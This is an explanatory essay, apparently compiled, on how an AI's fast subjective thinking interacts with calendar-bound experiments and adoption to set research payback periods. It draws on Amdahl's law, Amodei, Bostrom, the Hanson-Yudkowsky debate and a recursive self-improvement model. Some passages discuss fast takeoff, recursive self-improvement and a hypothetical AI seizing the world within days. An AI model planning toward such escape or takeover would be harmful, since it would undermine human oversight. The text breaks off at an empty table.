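# Research payback for fast-thinking AI: subjective time and calendar time

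## Two clocks and the payback of research

Research pays back when the gains from a result have covered the cost of finding it. Firms and funders measure that period in calendar years, and they rarely need to say so because the people who do the research and the people who use it think at about the same speed. An AI system that thinks faster than a person may do ten years' worth of reasoning in a few weeks, but cell cultures still grow and clinical trials still recruit patients at the usual pace. Does faster thinking give such a system reason to take on longer research, or do these waits leave the payback period about the same?

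Suppose an AI has three calendar years before its operator retires it or a rival product makes its work worthless. It could start on an invention that would take a team of people ten years. People with three years left would not attempt it. But if the AI thinks a hundred times faster than they do, it can do three hundred years of human-paced thinking in that time, so a ten-year project seems to fit easily. Whether it does depends on how much of the ten years is thinking.

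### The terms

Calendar time is the time that passes in the outside world. Subjective time is the amount of thinking an agent does, measured by how long a human would need to do it. The term does not imply that the AI experiences anything. The speed factor, s, is the number of years of human-paced thought the agent completes in one calendar year, so s = 100 in the case above.

The end of the third year is a deadline, written T, which is the calendar date, counted from the start, after which a result is worth nothing to the agent. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the economics of ever faster computation, calls deadlines time budgets and lists human lifetimes, corporate lifetimes and an organisation's next budget period among their sources. The planning horizon is a broader notion, meaning how far ahead results still carry weight in an agent's decisions.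 A deadline ends the horizon at one date, while a discount rate, the rate at which a result loses weight for each unit of delay, reduces that weight gradually. Whether the delay is measured in calendar time or subjective time depends on how the agent's goals are built.

Neither is the same as the "time horizon" in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR uses the phrase for the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how far ahead it plans.

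The payback period runs from the start of spending on a project until its gains have covered its cost. In the simplest case, the gains begin only when the research ends. A project that costs one million, takes two years and then earns half a million a year pays back after four years, two of research and two of earning. The payback period therefore cannot be shorter than the research, which is the part that faster thinking directly affects.

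### How long the project takes

Any project divides into thought and waiting. Thinking work, W, is the part that is thought, in years at human pace: reading, deriving, designing the next experiment, making sense of the last one. Waiting time, P, is the part, in calendar years, that thinking faster does not shorten. An agent with speed factor s gets through the thinking in W/s calendar years, so the whole project lasts

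D = W/s + P.

A human, for whom s = 1, takes time W + P. The speed-up is the human's time divided by the AI's, (W + P) / (W/s + P). As s grows, W/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches its upper limit, (W + P)/P.

Suppose the ten-year invention takes eight years of thought and two of waiting. This split is hypothetical, and the arithmetic in the table does not come from a published source.

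| Speed factor s | Calendar years (D) | Speed-up over a human | Subjective years, waits included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 28 |
| 100 | 2.08 | 4.8 | 208 |
| without limit | 2 | 5 | without limit |

The first tenfold increase in speed saves 7.2 calendar years. The next tenfold increase saves about nine months, and any further increase saves at most another four weeks. The AI with three years left can finish the project with ten weeks to spare at s = 10 and eleven months to spare at s = 100. It has only that remaining time to recoup the resources spent on the project. If the waiting had taken three years instead of two, no speed factor would have been enough.

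The last column is D multiplied by s, or W + sP. The eight years of thought remain eight, but each calendar year of waiting becomes s subjective years, so a project that drops from ten calendar years to about two grows from 10 subjective years to 208. This assumes the agent keeps running through the waits. If its operator switches it off until the results come in, the subjective total is eight years. So the table supports both the claim that fast thinking "shortens research" and the claim that it "makes the world unbearably slow."

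In computing, this ceiling is known as Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967) was arguing against the hope that many processors working in parallel would make computers enormously faster. He observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions in ordinary production runs went on managing data, which seemed to be sequential work. He thought a dedicated system might halve that share but was highly unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that this overhead alone would limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate. His paper contains no equations, but the usual modern statement, as given on the course page *Moore's Law*, is that if a proportion f of a job can run in parallel, the speed-up tends to 1/(1 − f) as processors multiply. Substituting W/(W + P) for f gives (W + P)/P. In the ten-year invention, as in Amdahl's machine with its data management halved, one-fifth of the job is fixed,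 so the ceiling is five.

Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. In a note to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel remarked that the sequential part can become a negligible share of the work as problems grow. Likewise, a research project with 800 years of thought and two of waiting would take people 802 years but an agent at s = 100 only ten, a speed-up of about eighty. A fast-thinking agent therefore gains most on projects that people would never have started, and least on those that are already mostly waiting.

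### The longest chain

The formula adds thinking time and waiting time as though each step had to finish before the next began, but steps in real projects overlap. Sandberg's more exact method separates the total computation a problem needs from its critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. Adding a million numbers takes one processor about a million steps, but a million processors can do it in about twenty rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the pair sums, and so on. The motion of three bodies under gravity can't be split up this way, because each position has to be computed from the last. Extra processors help to the extent that the critical path is shorter than the total computation, and no number of them can finish the job in less time than the critical path takes.

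In a research project the critical path likewise sets the shortest possible duration, so P should count only the waits on it. Suppose the two years of waiting are two year-long experiments. If the second tests the first's findings, they must run in sequence and P = 2. If neither needs the other's result, a laboratory with enough equipment can run them side by side, P falls to 1, and the agent at s = 100 finishes in 1.08 years. Twenty independent year-long experiments would also take one calendar year. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes the same point about how quickly AI could advance biology in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argues that because many experiments must build on earlier ones, a project such as a cure for cancer may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce.

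Thinking can also overlap with waiting. A scientist who writes up one result while the next culture grows adds no calendar time by writing. If all eight years of thought could run alongside the two years of waiting, the human team would need eight years instead of ten, and the agent at s = 100 would need 2 instead of 2.08. The overlap saves the human team two years but the agent only about a month, so at high speed factors, adding thinking time to waiting time is close enough.

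Delays on the critical path can also occur outside the laboratory. The time testers need to find a program's bugs is proportional to how long it runs between failures. Sandberg notes that internal faults show up quickly in fast software, but software that interacts with people or machines may run for a long time between failures however fast it computes, in which case its surroundings are the slow critical path.

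### Three things called "faster"

People who say that AI will do research "faster" may mean that it thinks more quickly, that there is more of it, or that it thinks better. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes these meanings, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, summarises his terms. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster, and the outside world seems very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on tasks that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, though it is not necessarily faster.

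Faster thinking raises s and shortens all of W/s, including the steps that depend on earlier ones. More copies shorten only the thinking that can be divided among them. Suppose half of the eight years of thought divides freely among workers and the other half is a chain of dependent steps. A hundred copies at human speed then need 4 years for the chain, 0.04 for the rest and 2 for the waits, about six years in all. A single agent at s = 100, which does the same hundred years of thinking per calendar year, needs 2.08 years. Amdahl similarly concluded that in computers, effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much.

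METR's definition of a task distinguishes work that can be split among many people from work that must be done in sequence. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them in an hour. A long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault. Amodei assumes both many copies and high speed, with millions of instances of a model each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This is one reason forecasts based on his picture are hard to compare with forecasts that assume only one of the two. How far copies can substitute for speed in actual AI research has to be measured.

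Better thought, unlike the other two, may lower both W, by finding a shorter argument, and P, by making an experiment unnecessary. In the example, an insight that removes one of two year-long experiments from the path saves a calendar year, while raising s from 100 to 1,000 saves 26 days.

### How fast current models run

Language model speeds are published in tokens per second. A token is a word or part of one, and a common rule of thumb is that an English token is about three-quarters of a word. The table takes its speeds and waiting times from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares commercial models, as it stood in late 2026. The conversions are simple arithmetic. In the experiment reported in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, adults read silently at 252 words a minute and talked about familiar topics at 175.

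| Model and effort setting | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of silent reading | Seconds before the answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 94 | about 4,200 | 17 | 627 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 89 | about 4,000 | 16 | 152 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 67 | about 3,000 | 12 | 348 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | about 71,000 | 280 | 0.6 |

An advanced typist types about 120 words a minute, so the three leading models write 25 to 35 times faster. That falls inside Amodei's range, which he based on a similar comparison of reading and writing speeds. Celeris-1, the fastest model on the list, is far above that range, but it has no intelligence score on the leaderboard.

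Putting 17 or 35 into the formula as s would be a mistake, and the first reason is in the last column. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting works for more than ten minutes before its answer begins, then needs about five seconds for 500 tokens. Over the whole interval, it delivers about 35 words a minute, less than a third of the typist's rate. That figure leaves out the reasoning the model produced during those ten minutes, and a person would also have stopped to think, so 35 words a minute is no better than 4,200 as a measure of thinking speed. At its "high" setting, the same model begins to answer after 47 seconds and scores 52 on the leaderboard's intelligence index, against 59 at "max". Better thought takes more calendar time here, and a single speed figure for the model doesn't show this tradeoff.

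A token doesn't measure a fixed amount of thinking either. *BIABench* (2026), which tests AI agents on analysing biological images, compared repeated runs at the same tasks. The longest third of runs scored within 0.03 of the shortest third, and output tokens showed the same pattern as time. Failed runs took a median of 21 minutes, while those that went reasonably well took 10. Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses gather about a billion. Words per minute is therefore an even worse measure of human thinking, because it captures almost none of the processing in between.

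Timing whole tasks gets closer to what the formula requires, but the results vary widely. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88.3 per cent less time than people on tasks that both completed, which makes them about eight and a half times faster. In *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), a study of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), the three models that matched strong human analysts were about 7.2 times faster than the analysts on one challenge and 4.2 times faster on another. METR says only that agents are typically several times faster on the software tasks they complete. It attributes much of this to agents taking fewer actions, because they often write in one go what a programmer would write in several attempts.

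On other work, agents are slower than people. *ComponentBench* (2026) had agents operate ordinary on-screen controls, and the quickest set-up took 3.7 times as long as a person, the slowest 21.5 times. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on web pages and games that keep changing while the model thinks. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. The same study ran six of the models under three clocks. Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort completed 70 per cent of the tasks when the environment was frozen while it thought, 14 per cent when the environment ran in real time, and 30 per cent when each token it generated advanced the environment by a fixed amount of simulated time, whatever the speed of the hardware. The tasks last minutes and provide little evidence about research that lasts years, but they isolate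 the effect of an environment that keeps changing while the model thinks.

Even a whole-task ratio is not s, because it includes any waits the agent could not shorten. If a tenth of the human analysts' time in the first reverse-engineering challenge had gone on such waits, for instance on slow tools, a measured ratio of 7.2 would imply a speed factor of about 23. Failed attempts require a correction in the opposite direction, because the favourable ratios come from successful runs. If an agent fails half its attempts, and its failures and successes take as long as those in *BIABench*, it spends 31 minutes for each success instead of 10, and a sevenfold lead shrinks to little more than twofold.

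## The case that fast thinking lengthens the research horizon

Some argue that fast thinking lengthens the research horizon because a fast agent can do hundreds of years of thinking before a deadline only a few calendar years away. They accept that experiments take calendar time, but claim that the agent can use some of that thinking to shorten the wait. Research that would take people too long to finish by the same deadline could then be worth starting.

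### A world in slow motion

Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds*, by the blogger Milan, quotes the passage of *Superintelligence* that gives figures. At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is correct, since four hours at the lower speed amount to about four and a half years of work, and a thousand years divided by a million is just under nine hours.

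To an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed, a teacup dropped from one metre would seem to take about an hour and a quarter to reach the carpet, because the fall lasts just under half a second. Bostrom's version of this example gives a slightly high figure of several hours, enough time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Everything the emulation wants someone to move, mix or heat would seem slowed by the same factor.

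According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, he suggests that such a mind might cope partly by being very tiny or virtual. A small limb finishes its movement sooner because it has less distance to cover, and objects inside a computer change as fast as the computer runs. Either way, the agent waits less by choosing different work, such as proofs, programs and microscopic machinery rather than trials on patients.

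Speed-ups of this size are estimated by comparing hardware, and nobody has measured one in a working system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, make the comparison in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it took a thousand sequential transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could still think ten thousand times faster than a person. They present this as what physics permits. They leave out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, and acknowledge that there is no agreed figure for it. Today's models finish some whole tasks four to eight times faster than people, about three orders of magnitude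 short of the ten-thousandfold speed-up.

### Trading thought for tests

Another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, concedes that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than humanity would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. It compares research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the ride to 12 minutes and the whole trip to 72, making the trip two and a half times faster. No car can make it more than three times faster, because the hour in the shop remains. This is the same ceiling, (W + P)/P, with riding time in place of thinking time.

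The page then argues that the comparison is too pessimistic. Driving faster doesn't shorten the hour in the shop, but thinking more can reduce the need for experimental results, and the page lists six ways it can do so.

An agent may study the observations it already has and find that they answer the question. The supplement's examples are robots whose controllers learn in simulation, and general relativity, which it says careful thinkers could accept before the eclipse observations of 1919. Simulation can replace the robots' physical trials only because people have already measured how joints, motors and friction behave.

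If the agent does need a test, it may find a quicker one that is about as reliable. Manufacturers often age a plastic in an oven to test whether it will last ten years. As a rule of thumb, reactions double in speed with every ten-degree Celsius rise, so at forty degrees above normal, ten years of ageing take seven and a half months. It takes thought to show that the same reaction does the damage at both temperatures.

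The agent can also run many quick, unreliable tests side by side. If a test is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority result of 21 runs is right about 97 per cent of the time, provided the errors are independent. If a line of cells responds to a drug differently from a human body, tests on 21 dishes of those cells will all be wrong in the same direction.

Combining several tests in one experiment also saves time, but the results are hard to interpret. Geneticists do this when they disable thousands of genes in one dish, a different gene in each cell, then sequence the survivors to work out which genes mattered. An agent that thinks fast enough can untangle the data in less calendar time than it would take to run the tests one by one.

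The fifth way is to build faster apparatus. The supplement describes an AI that orders a single bacterium able to make every drug it wants to try, instead of ordering the drugs separately, or a bacterium that takes instructions by radio so that the AI need not wait for technicians. Both ideas are speculative, and making and growing the organism would still take calendar time. The supplement cites the Human Genome Project as a precedent, since it mapped most of the genome in its last two years with improved methods and equipment.

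Finally, the agent can build something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. According to the supplement, the first GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that allowed for relativity and one that did not. This approach avoids the wait but costs more in materials, and it fails if none of the guesses is true.

People already put more thought into each test when tests are slow or expensive. Programmers can run a program every few minutes, so they try things and fix what breaks. Designers of space probes spend years getting the craft right before launch. They pack it with experiments and general-purpose instruments that they can direct from Earth, so they can test new ideas without building a new probe. A fast-thinking agent has reason to plan almost every test this carefully. At s = 1,000, a twelve-hour overnight culture lasts more than a year of subjective time.

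### The exchange rule

The supplement does not say when such a trade is worth making, but the formula D = W/s + P supplies a rule. Suppose an extra w years of thought remove Δ years of waiting. The project then lasts

(W + w)/s + P − Δ.

This is shorter than before whenever w/s is less than Δ, or in other words whenever

w < s × Δ.

For a person (s = 1), an extra year of thought brings the finish date forward only if it removes more than a year of waiting. An agent that thinks 100 times as fast (s = 100) finishes sooner even if it needs almost 100 subjective years of thought to remove one year of waiting.

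The ten-year invention takes eight years of thought and two years of waiting. Suppose twenty more years of thought would cut the waiting to one year.

| Speed factor s | Original plan (8 years of thought, 2 of waiting) | Trade (28 years of thought, 1 of waiting) | Calendar years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 29 | −19 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.8 | −1 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.08 | 1.28 | 0.8 |
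| 10,000 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The trade is clearly bad for people and still a mistake at s = 10, but it is well worth making at s = 100. Research methods that look wasteful to human scientists may therefore be the right ones for a faster agent. The rule applies only to waits on the critical path, since removing any other wait doesn't shorten the project.

Trading extra thought for less waiting can bring a project within a deadline that speed alone could not meet. For example, speed alone cannot meet a three-year deadline when the invention needs three years of waiting. If twenty extra years of thought remove one year of that waiting, the agent at s = 100 finishes in 2.28 years. In this sense fast thinking lengthens the research horizon, because a longer project now fits within the same deadline.

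How far this can go depends on how much extra thinking shortens the waiting. In a hypothetical project, W subjective years of thinking leave 25/W years of waiting, so doubling the thinking halves the waiting. For an agent that thinks s times as fast as a person, the total calendar time, W/s + 25/W, is shortest at W = 5√s, where it equals 10/√s. People would think for five years and wait for five. An agent at s = 100 would think for fifty subjective years, which take six calendar months, and wait another six months, finishing in one calendar year. At s = 10,000, it would finish in about five weeks. Research in this example speeds up only with the square root of s, so thinking a thousand times faster makes research about 32 times faster. This agrees with the supplement's concession, but the speed-up here has no ceiling.

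If the project also requires a one-year experiment that no amount of thought can remove, people take eleven years, the agent at s = 100 takes two, and no agent takes less than one. The agent's advantage therefore depends heavily on whether real projects contain such an experiment.

### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky had made a bolder version of the case in late 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts; "foom" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively fast. The two men disagreed mainly about whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world within weeks. Yudkowsky brought in the speed of thought with a thought experiment in his post *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008).

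The post starts from Moore's law, by which computing power doubles about every eighteen months. Yudkowsky asked whether this regularity depends on the passing of calendar time or on the amount of thinking that chip researchers do. History can't settle it, because for human researchers the two have always advanced together. He preferred the second reading and supposed that the researchers were themselves software running on the chips they designed. If computing speed grows as e^t when people do the research, then in the new world it grows as e^y, where y is the subjective time that has passed. Since y itself advances at the speed of the chips,

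dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t).

Computing speed goes to infinity at a finite date, C. Roughly, the first doubling takes eighteen calendar months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and the whole infinite series takes three years. Even a stall in progress would pass quickly. Yudkowsky imagined chips stagnating for the decade after 2020. If the researchers had started at human speed in 2008, eight doublings would have made them 256 times faster by 2020, and ten subjective years of stagnation would last two weeks on the calendar.

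He knew that physics forbids the infinity, and he called the set-up "not the tiniest bit realistic". He openly assumed that robotics would supply the researchers with fast sensors and manipulators. This assumption matters for research payback because, in D = W/s + P, it lets the waiting (P) shrink along with the thinking (W/s), so the whole project runs on subjective time. He added that if sensors and manipulators were the limit, the equation should use their rate of progress instead.

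Hanson replied beneath the post that the model was "extremely stark" and left out items that even the simplest growth models usually include. Later in the debate he argued that anyone who picks two things that speed each other up, and ignores diminishing returns, can build a model in which growth becomes infinite. In real economies dozens of factors change together, and the result is usually steady exponential growth. He also noted that firms such as Intel trade off workers' speed, as hours per week, against salary and experience, so a model in which only speed counts "misses an awful lot".

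Yudkowsky complained that the AI workers in Hanson's models were cheaper and more numerous than people but no faster. He considered this a serious omission because ten thousand researchers working for one year cannot do what a hundred researchers do in a hundred years. Hanson answered that he had discussed communities of faster emulations.

Hanson was right about the model, which produces an explosion because it assumes that everything else keeps pace with thought. His objection is much weaker against a second claim of Yudkowsky's, that a well-designed mind would need less sensory data than a human, though it would still need some. In *Hard Takeoff*, another of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky included humanity's inefficient use of its experimental data among the reserves an AI could draw on. The supplement's list builds on this idea. A commenter on the post objected that an AI could draw up many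 hypotheses but would still have to test them, and gave the Large Hadron Collider as an example.

By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved towards the commenter's view. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he no longer expected faster hardware to be a main driver of AI progress, and he granted that doubling the speed of astronomers would only make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. He thought most fields were different because most laboratories close at night. If instruments were the limit, he argued, laboratories would run them through the night, as particle accelerators do. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because cultures keep growing and furnaces keep cooling after the staff go home.

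He also expected that once thought became fast, investment would flow into faster sensors and manipulators, though he acknowledged that building them takes longer than rewriting an algorithm. In a footnote he imagined an AI that took over the world in four days and complained of waiting "twenty thousand subjective years" for its custom-ordered proteins. That implies the AI's subjective time ran about 1.8 million times faster than calendar time.

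One of his examples has since been partly tested. He suggested that if thought alone could predict the structure of proteins, advanced molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, now predicts many protein structures well, but that nanotechnology has not followed. The scientists who use AlphaFold think at human speed, so this is only weak evidence about what a much faster mind would do with the same predictions.

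### What the argument needs

The argument requires trades that remove the waits on the critical path. Some of the trades in the supplement need better thinking, not just more of it. For example, the supplement describes data that are enough "if you're smart enough to interpret it", and a mind that is merely fast may be unable to interpret them in any number of subjective years. *Superintelligence 5* summarises a possible answer from Bostrom, that a speed superintelligence could eventually create the other forms of superintelligence and so do indirectly what it could not do itself. That might take a long period of AI research, with its own waits.

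The argument also depends on computing being cheap, because the exchange rule counts only calendar time. In the example, the trade raises the thinking from eight years to 28, and someone has to pay for the computing for all of it. Under the original plan, the agent at s = 100 would wait 200 subjective years, so if it has no other work, it loses nothing by spending 20 of them on a way around the experiment. If it has a queue of mathematical problems that need no experiments, it could have spent those 20 years on them instead.

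## The case that payback stays tied to the calendar

An agent that thinks a hundred times faster than a person can do a lot of extra thinking to save a little waiting. But research also depends on cells, instruments, data, money and the people who apply the results, and none of these speeds up when thinking does. People who emphasize these inputs expect faster thinking to shorten the payback period at first and then to make less and less difference.

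### When more intelligence stops helping

In economics, the marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else unchanged. An air force with more pilots than planes gains little by training another pilot. Amodei suggests thinking about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He names five things that could hold research back when intelligence is plentiful.

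The outside world limits how fast research can go. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and working with hardware, materials, existing software and people also takes time. Researchers may also lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but accelerators produce too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under gravity, small errors grow exponentially. If an error grows tenfold every month, measuring the starting positions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only three months.

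People also impose constraints, through laws on clinical trials or reluctance to change their habits. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Physical laws also set limits. A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before they become unreliable, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

In the formula D = W/s + P, slow cells add to the waiting time P. Missing data add the years it takes to build an instrument, and legal constraints add the months a regulator takes to decide. But a project never finishes if it needs a forecast that chaos makes impossible or a chip that physical law rules out.

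Amodei applies the idea to biology, where he once worked. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, arguably drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks ingenuity limits these discoveries, because the same few researchers often make several of them and many could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. He therefore guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

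He is "very skeptical" that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years fitting into 5 to 10. Both would be speed-ups of a hundredfold or more, so his objection must be to the single year rather than the rate, because experiments that build on one another have a minimum duration. Suppose the longest chain in a century's worth of biology has ten rounds of experiments lasting six months each. Nobody could finish it in less than five years, and an agent with a one-year deadline could complete only two rounds, however fast it thought. But laboratories could run many such chains side by side, so a decade might hold several centuries' worth of progress.

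Proof can take longer than discovery. Amodei thinks biologists could double the human lifespan within his 5-to-10-year period but might not know they had done so, because the people treated would still have to live out the longer lifespan. An investor paid only on proof would wait decades.

Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first, but he expects it to find ways around many of them later. Researchers might use cells in a dish to learn what now requires live animals, build the bigger accelerator, or make clinical trials less necessary. He rejects the view that shortages of real-world data or social obstacles would leave better-than-human intelligence with very little to add.

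Readers who discussed Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong thought he still overstated how much calendar time would limit progress. One objected that he seems to assume AI systems will stay only a little smarter than the best humans for years. Another asked how anyone could be confident that a bottleneck can't be avoided when AI could put many times more intellectual labour into the problem than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. A third argued that humanlike robots alone would make physical experiments at least ten times faster than working through people. A gain that large is plausible only where manual work by humans is the slow part of the experiment.

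### Cells, signals and sluggish arms

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, had put the objection more bluntly in 2008. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that thinking cleverly enough about a problem is all it takes to solve it. He argues in *Thinkism* that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading and contemplating all the existing literature, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He does not doubt that AI can accelerate science. In a later essay, Kelly (2017) included the claim that intelligence is only one factor in progress among his "heresies" about superhuman AI.

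His best argument concerns simulation, an obvious way to replace waiting with thinking. He grants that people will one day simulate a cell much faster than real time. But they will still have to test the model against real cells, and those tests take as long as the cells do. A simulated cell could age and die in a minute, but checking whether real cells age the same way would take a cell's lifetime.

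A reader of Kelly's post replied that once much of reality has been copied into a "digital twin", a detailed software model, experimenting on the copy is itself thinking. The reply has some force, because once a two-year test establishes that a model is reliable, people can use it to answer the next thousand questions within its range without another wait. But questions outside that range need a new test, and a search for new inventions tends to lead to such questions.

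The most detailed reply is *Think Twice* (2013), which argues that people often have all the pieces of a discovery long before anyone puts them together. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight came in 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears, around 100 BC, and nobody made anything as complex for more than 1,400 years. In such cases, thinking may have been the only thing missing, though a lack of money or demand could also explain the delay. These examples were chosen because they came late, so they don't show how common such delays are.

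*Think Twice* also points to the Second World War. It lists radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers as products of six years, and guesses that innovation ran three to four times faster than before the war. The list gives the war too much credit, since engineers were already developing radar and jet engines in the 1930s. The war is still good evidence that money, urgency and many teams working in parallel can shorten projects that require a lot of physical work. But the researchers thought no faster than before, so it is not evidence about the speed factor.

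Sandberg describes how the outside world looks to a fast machine, in terms that do not depend on any particular science. To a fast sensor the world is dim and noisy, because little light or sound arrives in each short interval. A detector that collects 10,000 photons in a second can measure brightness to within about 1 per cent. If it takes a hundred readings a second, each reading uses about 100 photons and has an error of about 10 per cent. The agent can average the readings, but it needs a full second of them to get back to 1 per cent. Thinking faster does not improve the measurement, because its precision is limited by the number of photons that have arrived.

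Moving things is slow for a similar reason. A signal traveling at speed v takes 2L/v seconds to reach the end of a limb of length L and return, and a processor running at f cycles a second completes 2Lf/v cycles in that time. (Sandberg's printed formula divides by f, apparently by mistake, since a faster processor completes more cycles in the same time.) The limb then takes time to respond, and in many physical systems this response time also grows with length.

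The remedies are brighter sources, broader sensors and smaller, closer machinery. Sandberg concludes that fast computation helps small systems in intense environments more than large systems that deal with weak, uncertain signals. By that standard, fast thought should help experiments with lasers on a chip a great deal and a study of slow changes in a forest very little.

Equipment also has to be built. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 forum post, points out that an AI can't use an advanced construction method until it has built a factory to make the machine tools for it, and it must build that factory by older, slower methods. A commenter answered that self-copying molecular machines could double in number about every 100 seconds. At that rate one machine would become a million in just over half an hour, but nobody has built such a machine, and developing the first one would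 take experiments.

### From invention to use

Even instant research would not bring instant payback if people take years to adopt the result. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this argument about AI itself in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives an example of each. Creating the next version of a language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

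Narayanan makes this claim in a slide headed "Adoption happens at human speed". He cites estimates that 40 per cent of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, which raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. On these estimates, an hour of use adds about a quarter to that hour's output, so the total gain is small mostly because people use AI for few of their working hours.

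The earlier example project costs one million, needs two years of research and then earns half a million a year. Suppose its customers instead arrive gradually, so that income rises in a straight line from zero to that level over four years. The project then earns one million over those four years, and payback takes six years. If a fast agent does the research in a month for the same money, payback still takes four years and a month, so making the research 24 times faster shortens payback by only about a third.

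Institutions cause some of the delay. An Arena Magazine essay on Amodei's question observes that people have for decades had creative ideas for reforming American health care and defence procurement, but lack the political will. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who expect advanced AI to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

Narayanan and Kapoor have held to their position as the models have improved. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them new readers, since their argument did not depend on any one product release. In June 2026 they still described AI there as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". Narayanan also told an interviewer, in remarks published by O'Reilly, that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems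 build better AI systems, would follow the usual patterns if it happened.

That last claim is the most open to dispute. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson, who greatly admires the essay, contrasts it with the belief that AI able to write its own code will begin a cycle of self-improvement. A laboratory that uses its own system to build the next one doesn't have to persuade law firms to adopt it. The same is true of any invention its owner can use directly, such as a better trading method or a cheaper way to run a data centre. Diffusion therefore delays payback mainly when the gains depend on many other people.

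### The length of a development cycle

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Mikhail Burtsev, September 2026) derives a calendar limit even for self-improving AI, which would seem to be the best case for fast thought because both the research and its product are software. The paper models the effects of a small gain in an AI system's research ability. The gain makes later research more productive, but part of the benefit is lost in testing and integration, and further progress becomes harder. R is the strength of the feedback that survives, divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. If R is above 1, each gain produces a larger one in the next development cycle. If R is below 1, the gains fade.

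The length of a cycle, τ, is the calendar time between an improvement and its return as higher research productivity in a successor system. The growth rate of the gains, λ, then satisfies

λ/k + 1 = R × e^(−λτ),

where k is research throughput, measured as the pace of progress multiplied by the rate at which progress gets harder. As k grows without limit, λ/k shrinks to zero. What remains is e^(λτ) = R, so λ tends to ln(R)/τ.

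Suppose R = 1.5 and τ is half a year. Solving the equation gives these growth rates:

| Research throughput k (per year) | Growth rate λ (per year) | Time for gains to double |
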